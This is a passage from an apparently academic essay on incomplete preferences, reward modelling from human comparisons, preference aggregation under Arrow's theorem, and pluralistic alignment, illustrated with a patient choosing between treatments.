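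This argument is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences, because someone with cyclic preferences wants to make every trade. The patient with incomplete preferences may make these exchanges but doesn't have to, so they can avoid the loss by following a rule such as never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, a patient who has given up A+ must refuse A.

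The patient always has a choice that the rule permits. Suppose that what they hold is not worse than anything they have turned down. If the next offer is not better than what they hold, they can refuse it. If it is better, they can accept it, because anything better than the new option would also be better than the old one, and they have turned down nothing better than the old one. Either way, what they hold is still not worse than anything they have turned down.

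Critics can object that the rule makes choices depend on history. A patient who holds B may accept A if they have never been offered A+, but must refuse A if they have, even though the treatments are the same in both cases. A defender can reply that the history matters because the patient is judging a series of choices by its outcome. Someone who knew all the offers in advance would avoid any plan that ended in A when another ended in A+. The rule lets a person who did not foresee the offers avoid the same loss.

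The waste caused by inconsistent trade-offs is a harder problem. Suppose an assistant manages the patient's care and treats any rate from eight to eighteen months of life per point of mobility as permissible. It accepts a drug that adds one point and shortens life by fourteen months. Later it turns down a therapy that would add one point and shorten life by ten months. Each decision is permissible, but refusing the drug and accepting the therapy would have given the patient the same mobility and four more months of life.

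To avoid this waste, the assistant has to apply the rule to whole courses of treatment rather than to each decision separately. Once it has given up fourteen months for one point, it should accept a trade of ten months for another. In effect, its first decision has ruled out every exchange rate below fourteen months per point. As it makes more decisions, the range of remaining rates narrows, and its behaviour looks more and more like that of an agent with a single rate.

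Defenders of completeness can fairly say they predicted this, since an agent that avoids waste ends up making consistent trade-offs. But consistency does not favour any one rate. If the assistant had refused the drug, it could have gone on to behave just as consistently at nine months a point. If it makes its first decision at random and then sticks to it for the sake of consistency, chance also determines the trade-offs in the patient's later care.

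## Can a model learn from people that two options are incomparable?

A set of utility functions can leave treatments A and B unranked, but an assistant would still need evidence that a particular patient's ranking has a gap there. The forms used to collect data for reward models usually make people pick one response, which hides any gap. Adding an "incomparable" box will help only if people have such gaps and can report them in a way that an algorithm can use.

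### Do people have gaps in their preferences?

Economists have looked for gaps in people's preferences by offering them gambles for money. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked students to choose between two urns of 100 balls. They won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. The students knew the contents of urn A, which went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, five balls at a time. Urn B held red and black balls in unknown proportions. In each decision they could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for them.

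This experiment applies the small-improvement argument. If 45 winning balls in urn A made the urns equally good, 50 would make urn A better, so a student who put a single value on urn B should tick the box at most once. But 48 per cent of the 35 students in the main analysis ticked it at least twice, usually in consecutive decisions. The researchers left out another 20 students who had made plainly worse choices, such as turning down a certain win. When a certain €7.50 replaced urn B, 90 per cent of a new group ticked the box at most once, so carelessness about near-ties does not explain the pattern.

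Some students may have liked leaving the choice to chance, which hedges against urn B holding few winning balls. To check, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports another experiment that measured how much people would pay to randomise, assuming that someone with complete preferences who wanted to hedge would pay something. Of the participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as though their preferences were incomplete and about a third as though they liked randomising. The rest fitted both explanations. Incomplete preferences are therefore the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants.

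Opening urn B would have closed those gaps, but the patient already knows the facts about A and B. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to separate doubts about facts from doubts about tastes. Their 639 online participants compared 50 pairs of gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they didn't know. To encourage careful answers, the researchers said that an algorithm would learn each person's tastes, ignoring any question marked "don't know", and use them to pick a gamble for that person.

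About 39 per cent of participants used "don't know" at least once, but in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They did not use it to express indifference. When the researchers paired a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent chose "don't know". The gambles that people could not rank also differed from each other more than those they ranked equally.

Uncertainty about the odds explained little of this. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still reported one. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from people's attitudes to risk.

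Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that participants could in principle have earned more by answering this kind of form untruthfully. The criticism is fair, but there is little sign that people did so. Participants also chose between the same gambles for ordinary payment, and those choices matched 86 per cent of the strict preferences they stated on this form. Halevy and colleagues avoid the problem by having people bet on which of two shapes is larger, with the option of mixing the bets. Many choices fitted standard expected utility theory. Even much more flexible theories often could not explain the rest if they assumed complete preferences.

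Evidence from ordinary goods is more mixed. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people could pick several items from each of 50 menus, and most came close to maximising a utility function with a few ties. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some participants were allowed to put off choosing. For most of those who did, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences described their choices better than a complete ranking.

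Gaps therefore exist, but they seem uncommon when the options are simple. Nielsen and Rigotti expect more of them when options differ in several ways at once, as treatments do. That is plausible, but experiments with small gambles cannot show how often patients face such gaps.

### What happens when people have to choose

Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also answered all 50 questions on a form that offered only the two gambles. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7 per cent of strict preferences to 4.0 per cent of forced choices. People's forced choices contradicted 14 per cent of the strict preferences they stated on the other form. These reversals were most common on the questions where other participants had answered "don't know" (a correlation of about 0.8). This suggests that some people have gaps in their preferences that they are unaware of.

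If every reversal indicates a gap, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is probably much too high, because someone with a complete ranking who made a mistake on one answer in twenty would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one reversal in 50 questions. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish hidden gaps from choices that vary at random.

A learning algorithm has the same difficulty. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine that assumes complete preferences. The person may pick A one day and B the next because their values favour neither, but the machine can only attribute the reversal to limited rationality. This also weakens the case for human oversight, since a machine has less reason to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes.

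Suppose the patient answers three questions many times each. They always pick A+ over A, but split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot reproduce this, because the even splits would require A and A+ to have the same score as B, and the formula would then predict an even split between A+ and A too. The best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and A+. With those scores, the formula predicts that the patient will pick A+ over B 68 per cent of the time, B over A 68 per cent of the time, and A+ over A 82 per cent of the time. All three predictions are wrong, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not improve them.

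A patient who settled every such question by habit, say by always ticking the treatment that comes first in the alphabet, would create a different problem. Their answers would be consistent, so the machine would learn a preference for A that the patient does not have.

### Learning from four labels

Developers often throw away comparisons that raters cannot decide. Drago and colleagues think these comparisons are useful because they show where a person's objectives conflict. In their framework, a person sees two courses of action and gives one of four labels: the first is preferred, the second is preferred, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. The algorithm then scores each option on several objectives, looking for scores that would make those labels likely.

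They set requirements for any formula that links scores to labels:

- If one option is far better on every objective, "preferred" must be the likeliest label for it.
- If the options score the same on every objective, "equally good" must be the likeliest.
- If each option is far better than the other on some objective, "incomparable" must be the likeliest.

Their own formula extends Bradley–Terry. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each, which is negative if it trails. Each label gets a strength:

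| Label | Strength |
|---|---|
| First preferred | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Second preferred | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ × \|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 + β |

A label's probability is *e* raised to its strength, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four labels. The parameters α and β describe how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable in general, and γ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. With one objective and only the first two labels, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. With two objectives, it meets the requirements whenever α > 0, β ≤ 0 and γ > 0.

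Take years and mobility as the two objectives, with γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0. A leads B by five years and trails by five points of mobility, so the two "preferred" labels have strength 0. "Equally good" has strength 0.5, and "incomparable" has 0.5 × 10/√2, or about 3.54. Raising *e* to these powers gives 1, 1, 1.65 and 34.3, so the probability of "incomparable" is 34.3/37.96, or about 0.90. The same calculation for other pairs, including treatment C with its 7.9 years and full mobility, gives:

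| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| A+ and B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| A+ and A | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| C and A | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The model treats A and B as a hard choice, and the choice remains hard when A+, with its extra six months, replaces A. The model also gets the easy choice between C and A right, which a Pareto front on years and mobility does not settle. Its weakest result is for A+ and A. The most likely label is "equally good", even though A+ gives more years and the same mobility, because half a year is a small difference on this scale. If the patient reliably preferred A+, fitting the model to their answers would stretch the scale. At ten times the scale, the probability that they prefer A+ rises to 0.62.

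The formula also handles large improvements poorly. Adding years to A strengthens "A preferred", but it also strengthens "incomparable" by widening the gap between A's lead on one objective and its deficit on the other. With these settings, A would have to give about 24 more years before "A preferred" became the most likely label against B. Few patients would need that many extra years to prefer A. If the two objectives were instead the weighted sums from the earlier multi-utility example, about 20 extra months would be enough. The model's usefulness therefore depends heavily on which objectives it learns.

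### Why the scores are hard to recover

Fitting such a model means adjusting the scores to reduce a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label the person chose. In ordinary Bradley–Terry, the loss is a convex function of the difference between scores. This means it is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest level.

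Drago and colleagues prove that no formula for two or more objectives can meet their requirements and have a convex loss for every label. To see why, suppose the patient in the example has labelled a pair incomparable. If the model gives the first option a lead of 5 on years and a deficit of 5 on mobility, the loss is about 0.10. Swapping the lead and the deficit gives the same loss. Halfway between these two cases, where the options score equally on both objectives, the loss is 1.54. An algorithm that starts on one side of this hump may never reach the other, even if the other side would fit the rest of the patient's answers better.

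For two objectives, the paper describes a procedure that can find the best fit in a reasonable time if the options have a fixed number of features. It leaves the problem open for three or more objectives. If the algorithm stops at a local minimum, the guarantee on its accuracy includes an error term that more data does not remove. This term grows with how often people answer "incomparable", so the guarantee is weakest for the people whose values conflict most.

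A model that fits the labels perfectly may still not reveal what the objectives are. With two objectives, the labels determine the scores except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores would produce the same labels. An assistant could then predict every answer a patient gave about years, mobility and pain without scoring any of the three separately. The labels always determine the total of the scores across objectives.

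Designers must also tell the algorithm how many objectives to look for. This is easy enough when they already know which objectives conflict, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. Inferring the number from a person's answers is much harder, because finding the smallest adequate number is NP-hard. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro, 2025) reports that even testing whether someone's choices fit some preference becomes computationally hard once we stop assuming that preferences are complete.

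The formula has another weakness when there are many objectives. Drago and colleagues want an option that is better on every objective to be more likely to be labelled "preferred" than "incomparable". With two objectives, this holds if γ is below about 0.71. At γ = 0.8, if two treatments gave the same mobility and one gave ten more years, the model would assign a probability of 0.66 to the label "incomparable". With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets both this condition and the original requirements.

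These results are theorems, illustrated in a simulated grid world, and they assume that people label options roughly as the formula predicts. They show that an algorithm can in principle learn from a fourth label, and that two or three objectives are much more manageable than ten.

### Can people tell incomparability from doubt?

Wang thinks the labels would be unreliable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have started out undecided and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The choice looks the same in each case, so an AI system trained on it cannot reliably learn what the person values. Wang calls this the unreliability problem.

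An "incomparable" box on the form would help only if people could tell incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty. Wang doubts that they can, because the distinction takes careful conceptual work and most people are unfamiliar with the idea of incomparability. Developers could hire experts as labellers, but a small group would not represent everyone else, and Wang thinks their judgements would lack democratic legitimacy.

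Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had no such training, and they still distinguished indifference from not knowing. In another test, the researchers replaced some of the payoffs with symbols for 200 new participants. They explained that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20, and that different symbols stood for different amounts. Three of the pairs gave these results:

| Payoffs (not a verb, verb) | Strict preference | The same | Don't know |
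|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, *x*) and ($14, *x*) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, *x*) and ($8, *x*) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, *x*) and ($14, *y*) | 13% | 51% | 36% |

People made the quite subtle judgement that they could rank the first two pairs without knowing *x*. But the last row supports Wang's other worry, because the 36 per cent who answered "don't know" were missing a fact, yet gave the same answer as people whose values left them undecided. If patients did this, Drago and colleagues' algorithm would treat their lack of information as a conflict between objectives. The parameter β could account for a constant rate of confusion, but not a rate that varied between treatments.

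Researchers can detect incomparability without relying on people to understand the word. Cettolin and Riedl's students revealed gaps in their preferences by choosing "indifferent" more often than true indifference would allow. An assistant could also give the patient the small-improvement test. Someone who prefers A+ to A but calls both equal to B is not indifferent in the strict sense.

That pattern rules out indifference but not doubt, because a patient who suspects that one treatment is better, without knowing which, would also be unmoved by six more months. To find out, the assistant can supply the missing facts and ask again. If the patient forms a preference after visiting a rehabilitation ward, they were undecided at least partly because they lacked information. If they remain undecided after learning everything they want to know, incomparability becomes more likely, though epistemicists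 would say that the patient still doesn't know which treatment is better. The assistant does not have to settle that dispute, since in either case it has no more facts to offer and the patient has no preference for it to follow.

This makes Wang's objection much stronger against mass data collection than against a conversation with one patient. Raters who compare thousands of pairs of responses will not answer follow-up questions about each pair. Developers could still ask them about a small sample, to estimate roughly how often raters choose "incomparable" because they didn't understand the question.

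### The same behaviour fits many preferences

Every attempt to learn preferences from behaviour faces a more basic problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone does not determine what a person prefers, because it depends on both their preferences and how they turn those preferences into choices. A patient who picks B may prefer B and choose what they prefer, or prefer A and choose the opposite of what they prefer. They may also have no preferences and just be disposed to tick B. Each account can be extended to predict everything the patient will ever do.

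Watching the patient for longer does not help, because all the accounts fit the new behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account is not enough either. Reversing both the patient's preferences and the way they choose turns the sensible account into the perverse one, and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The account with no preferences may even be simpler than the true one.

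This result still holds if a fourth label is added, because ticking "incomparable" is also behaviour. A patient who ticks it might have a gap in their preferences, or might have a complete ranking but dislike giving verdicts on matters of life and death. What the patient says in conversation can be interpreted in the same ways.

The best reply is that nobody learns about other people without assumptions. We assume that people mostly try to get what they want and mostly mean what they say. A machine can start from the same assumptions, which rule out the patient who always chooses the opposite of what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows this, but it means designers must supply the assumptions, because the machine cannot discover them by observation.

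Choice data can reveal something about gaps in people's preferences under fairly modest assumptions. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs can be incomparable. They show that even totals of how many people chose each option place limits on how those utilities could vary across a population. With an instrumental variable, roughly an outside influence on choice that is unrelated to people's hidden tastes, such data can sometimes rule out that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to votes in Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. The result is a range of possibilities for a population, and it would not tell an assistant whether one patient finds A and B incomparable.

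Completeness is itself an assumption about how preferences produce choices, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't justify keeping it in ordinary reward models. A learner that allows for gaps in preferences may mistake a reluctant patient for an undecided one, but if it assumes completeness, it will treat every undecided patient as preferring one option or ranking them equally, and no answer the patient gives can correct it.

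## Can one model represent people who disagree?

Developers usually fit a reward model to pooled comparisons from many raters, and the resulting scores hide disagreement whether the raters split evenly or lean one way. If 55 per cent favour an answer recommending treatment A over one recommending treatment B, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the first answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The gap is the same whether the raters form two opposed camps or are all nearly undecided. If there are two camps, almost half the raters will think the higher-scoring answer is wrong.

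### Pooling is a kind of vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that, with enough data on evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

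Suppose treatment E gives two and a half years at a mobility of 6, slightly worse than B in both respects. Of 100 patients, 60 rank A first, then B, then E. The other 40 care more about mobility and rank B first, then E, then A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| E | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

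B wins, although most patients put A first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers predicts that about 58 per cent of patients prefer B to A, but 60 per cent prefer A. Without E in the data, A would win, so the ranking of A and B depends on a treatment that nobody would choose. Raters who understood this could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 patients who prefer A falsely ranked E above B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

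Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but a poorer student may never learn how they could afford college. Ranking responses by average utility would favour mentioning the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

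Their alternative gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on comparisons that Anthropic had collected in two parts. Raters chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. The model had no label showing which part a comparison came from. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower combined figure indicated that the model was missing information that affected the raters' choices.

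The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both parts preferred the harmful response 25 per cent of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly less accurate about ordinary helpfulness. Distributional models that didn't use the low end did worse than the standard one, so the benefit came from scoring responses that way.

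A wide range of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not who disagrees. The method also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it cannot record that the people who like the answer recommending treatment A are the same people who dislike the one recommending treatment B. A system that avoided every response with a wide range might refuse to recommend either treatment.

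### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Designers could try to follow the majority on each pair instead, but majorities can contradict each other. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example of three raters and three options. Suppose the options are a frank reply, a gentle one and a brief one:

| Rater | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
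| First | Frank | Gentle | Brief |
| Second | Gentle | Brief | Frank |
| Third | Brief | Frank | Gentle |

Two of the three raters prefer a frank response to a gentle one, two prefer a gentle response to a brief one, and two prefer a brief response to a frank one. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

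No reward function can reproduce these majorities. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The frank reply would have to score 0.69 above the gentle one, the gentle one 0.69 above the brief one, and the brief one 0.69 above the frank one. These differences add up to 2.08, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero. The best-fitting model gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) makes the same point about choice data in economics, where a group of consistent people can look irrational to a researcher who treats them as one representative person.

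The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority rule. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule can always produce a complete and transitive group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

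A reward model always produces a complete and transitive ranking, so any method of training one on everyone's rankings must sometimes break one of Arrow's conditions. Bradley–Terry breaks the second condition, as treatment E showed. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Rules that also use strength of preference can avoid its result, but they need a common scale for comparing different people's preferences, which comparison data do not provide. Amartya Sen later proved a result related to Arrow's about leaving some decisions to individuals.

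*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that these conflicts depend partly on how much detail a reward model can represent. If the model represents two responses by the same vector, it must give them the same score. The paper splits the model's avoidable error into exactly two parts. "Embedding loss" comes from treating different responses as the same, and "agreement cost" comes from forcing the remaining pooled preferences onto one scale.

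A model that gave every response the same vector would have no agreement loss, because it would predict an even split on every pair, but it would learn nothing. More detailed vectors reduce the embedding loss, but they also let the model distinguish more responses, and comparisons among those responses may form cycles. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on each loss, and as detail increases, one bound falls and the other rises. In experiments on data including joke ratings and sushi rankings, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Training the vectors and scores together does not guarantee finding that level.

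The experiments do not give developers a reason to use cruder models, because a model that cannot tell a frank reply from a gentle one leaves the raters' disagreement about them unresolved. They also do not show that cycles are common, because agreement cost includes milder conflicts, such as majorities that form no cycle but whose sizes no set of scores can match.

### Three aims for a pluralistic system

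Some researchers have stopped looking for a single best answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An assistant would explain the case for A and the case for B. The name comes from the "Overton window" of views that are acceptable in public debate.
- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a particular viewpoint on request. If the patient asked the assistant to put independence first, it would argue from that value.
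- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a given population does. If 55 per cent of people would choose A, the assistant would recommend A 55 per cent of the time.

Matching the distribution of people's views is an odd way to advise a patient, who would in effect get a recommendation picked at random. It makes more sense for a system that predicts how a town would vote on a new hospital.

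*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) stresses that success at one aim is not evidence of success at another, and that every test must specify whose views count. Suppose two equally large groups disagree, with 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favouring a policy. A model that reversed the two figures would match the overall population perfectly but be badly wrong about both groups. The survey, which covers work up to October 2026, found 29 studies that specified both an aim and whose views counted, of which only four tested Overton pluralism.

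### Presenting the range of views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,208 Americans about three contested questions each, from a set of 60. Participants wrote down what they thought, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight language models represented their views. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike. The paper counted a model as covering a group's view if the group rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

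On average, the models covered 39 per cent of the views on a question. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the figure to only 69 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A bland centrist answer can seem politically unbiased while leaving out most views. Among the seven models for which Poole-Dayan and colleagues had measures of both coverage and apparent slant, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

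Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured whether opposing sides approve of the same answer. They recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. As well as the default answers of five models, they tested answers that GPT-5.4 wrote for one side or for both. The balanced version had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

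| GPT-5.4's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People who disagreed about an issue could therefore agree on a good answer to a question about it, and most approved of a balanced answer almost as much as one that took their side. Abortion was an exception. Conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Dividing opinion into two sides can also leave out views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct views on gun control, and an answer could satisfy both main camps while omitting several of those views.

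Researchers have also tried to build Overton pluralism into AI systems. In an earlier design, Modular Pluralism, a main model combines comments from several smaller models that represent different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with the separate claims people make when they discuss a question freely. Models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed their own belief. A patient who mentions leaning towards B may therefore hear less of the case for A while it could still change their mind.

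### Adopting a viewpoint and matching a population

Training a language model to follow instructions can make it worse at representing people who differ from its default. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested steerability largely by showing models some of a person's answers and asking them to predict the next one. Instruction training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in seven.

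Their own method takes a model trained only to predict text and trains it further on survey answers, personal preferences, random draws and other data where many outputs are valid. On individual answers from the World Values Survey, their version of Qwen3 14B was right 44.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The gain in accuracy is small, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 19 for the ordinary version. An assistant needs confidence estimates that match its accuracy to decide whether to ask the patient or rely on a prediction.

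The method also helped models match the opinions of populations. On national opinion surveys, answers from the Gemma model trained with it diverged from people's answers by an average of 0.077, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.270 for the instruction-trained version. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Refusals limit steering too. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited could not or would not argue for authoritarian positions, or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Developers may want some of those refusals. A model can also give correct outputs without adopting the viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organisation's way of making decisions. It found that, in one domain, models with very different scores for following the process were about equally accurate. A model could likewise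 predict that a patient will choose B without using the patient's reasons.

Recent studies suggest that models are still poor substitutes for a population. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to questions about affordable housing, measuring the distance between sets of answers from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A Qwen model's answers were on average 0.56 from those of people with the same party and housing tenure, while two matched samples of people were 0.10 apart.

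Models' answers are often more uniform than people's. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the spread in people's responses. Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93 per cent. It ranked second at matching populations but eighteenth at predicting individuals. A model that forecasts a vote very well may therefore be poor at predicting what one patient wants.

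### A reward function for each person

Personalised reward models avoid pooling by scoring responses separately for each person. Few people answer enough questions to train a model of their own, so one common design learns a shared set of features from everybody and a short list of weights for each person.

Suppose the features are years and mobility, and a patient gives years a weight of *w* and mobility a weight of 1 − *w*. A then scores 2 + 6*w* and B scores 7 − 4*w*, so a patient who prefers A to B must have a *w* above 0.5. If the same patient prefers a treatment scoring (7, 4) to A, *w* must be below about 0.67. These two answers narrow *w* enough to predict many of the patient's other choices.

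The model does not combine people's rankings, so cycles between people are no longer a problem. But it still ranks every pair of treatments for each patient, including pairs the patient finds incomparable. It also cannot represent a value that is missing from the shared features. If hardly anyone in the data cared about walking in the hills, no weights would describe the patient who does.

Some methods sort people into hidden groups or summarise each person's values in a few sentences. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to a real value or community. They recommend checking that the component stays stable across different samples of data, and asking people whether researchers have labelled it correctly.

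### What the losers are owed

Suppose the hospital can afford to run only one treatment programme, and 60 of its patients want A while 40 want B. Perfect personalised models would predict what each patient wants, but they wouldn't settle which programme to run. A critic can add that no formula for combining the models gives the 40 a reason to accept A. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that pluralism in a system's outcomes should be evaluated separately from pluralism in the procedures behind it. The hospital could represent the 40 patients' wishes accurately and still give those patients no say in how it uses that information.

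Copying the distribution of opinion is not neutral either. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that somebody has to choose the population, and that existing opinions may reflect inequality. For instance, patients who have never had access to good rehabilitation may expect little from B.

Social choice theorists can reply that the hospital has to fund something, so it will favour some patients over others whether or not anyone writes down a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about reward learning, where every training objective implies some rule for collective decisions. Designers who know this can choose the rule deliberately. Dong and colleagues cite Hollender and Kraiczy, who showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry data can make the model follow majority preferences when these are consistent. That would rank A above B in the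 earlier example, even with E in the data. Other designers maximise the satisfaction of the worst-served group.

This reply makes the choice of rule explicit and open to criticism, but it gives the 40 patients no reason why the hospital should follow the majority rather than help whichever group would otherwise do worst.

Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. In the Pell Grant example, a poorer student could object to losing the chance of college, while a richer student could object only to reading an irrelevant paragraph. However many richer students there are, none of them has a complaint as serious as the poorer student's. John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" gives the same result, because people who did not know their family's income would want the chatbot to mention the grant. Stray and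 colleagues appeal to Rawls to defend balanced approval as a standard of neutrality, since it treats the two sides symmetrically.

The hospital's decision is harder because patients on both sides have serious complaints. People can also approve of a balanced answer without consenting to a policy. Both sides can accept an even-handed explanation of abortion because it leaves the law as it is, but the hospital's decision will deny some patients the treatment they want. If the hospital only predicts which principle its patients would accept, it relies on hypothetical consent, which Enoch thinks cannot give people sovereignty over a decision.

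Legitimacy therefore depends partly on what happens outside the model. Arrow's theorem applies to elections too, but losers often accept the result because they could argue their case, vote and try again later. People who compare chatbot responses for pay may not realise that they are in effect voting, and they may not include the people the system affects. A hospital could publish its rule for combining patients' preferences, let patients challenge it and review the decision every year. If it could afford both programmes, it would not need to combine the preferences, and 60 patients wanting A would be no reason to give A to the other 40.

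## Can the worth of choosing be written into an objective?

In Russell's complete futures, "B, chosen by the patient" and "B, chosen by the assistant" are different outcomes, so an objective can give them different utilities. The economist Amartya Sen worked out the idea two decades before Russell's book.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes a "culmination outcome", which is the end result, from a "comprehensive outcome", which also includes how the result came about and who chose it. He imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but who would not rush to take it. An observer who records only where people sit would find this guest inconsistent. Once the description includes who picked the chair, the guest has an ordinary ranking, with being led to the chair at the top and rushing to take it at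 the bottom.

This device can explain too much. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X looks irrational, but the cycle disappears if "X when Y was available" counts as a different outcome from "X when Z was available". Designers therefore need independent evidence that a detail matters to people before adding it to the description of an outcome. Who made the decision is a good candidate, because people complain when others decide for them and, in at least one experiment, paid to decide for themselves.

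### Rewards without memory

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. This is narrower than a ranking of whole futures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them, and one of those tasks is doing what a patient asked.

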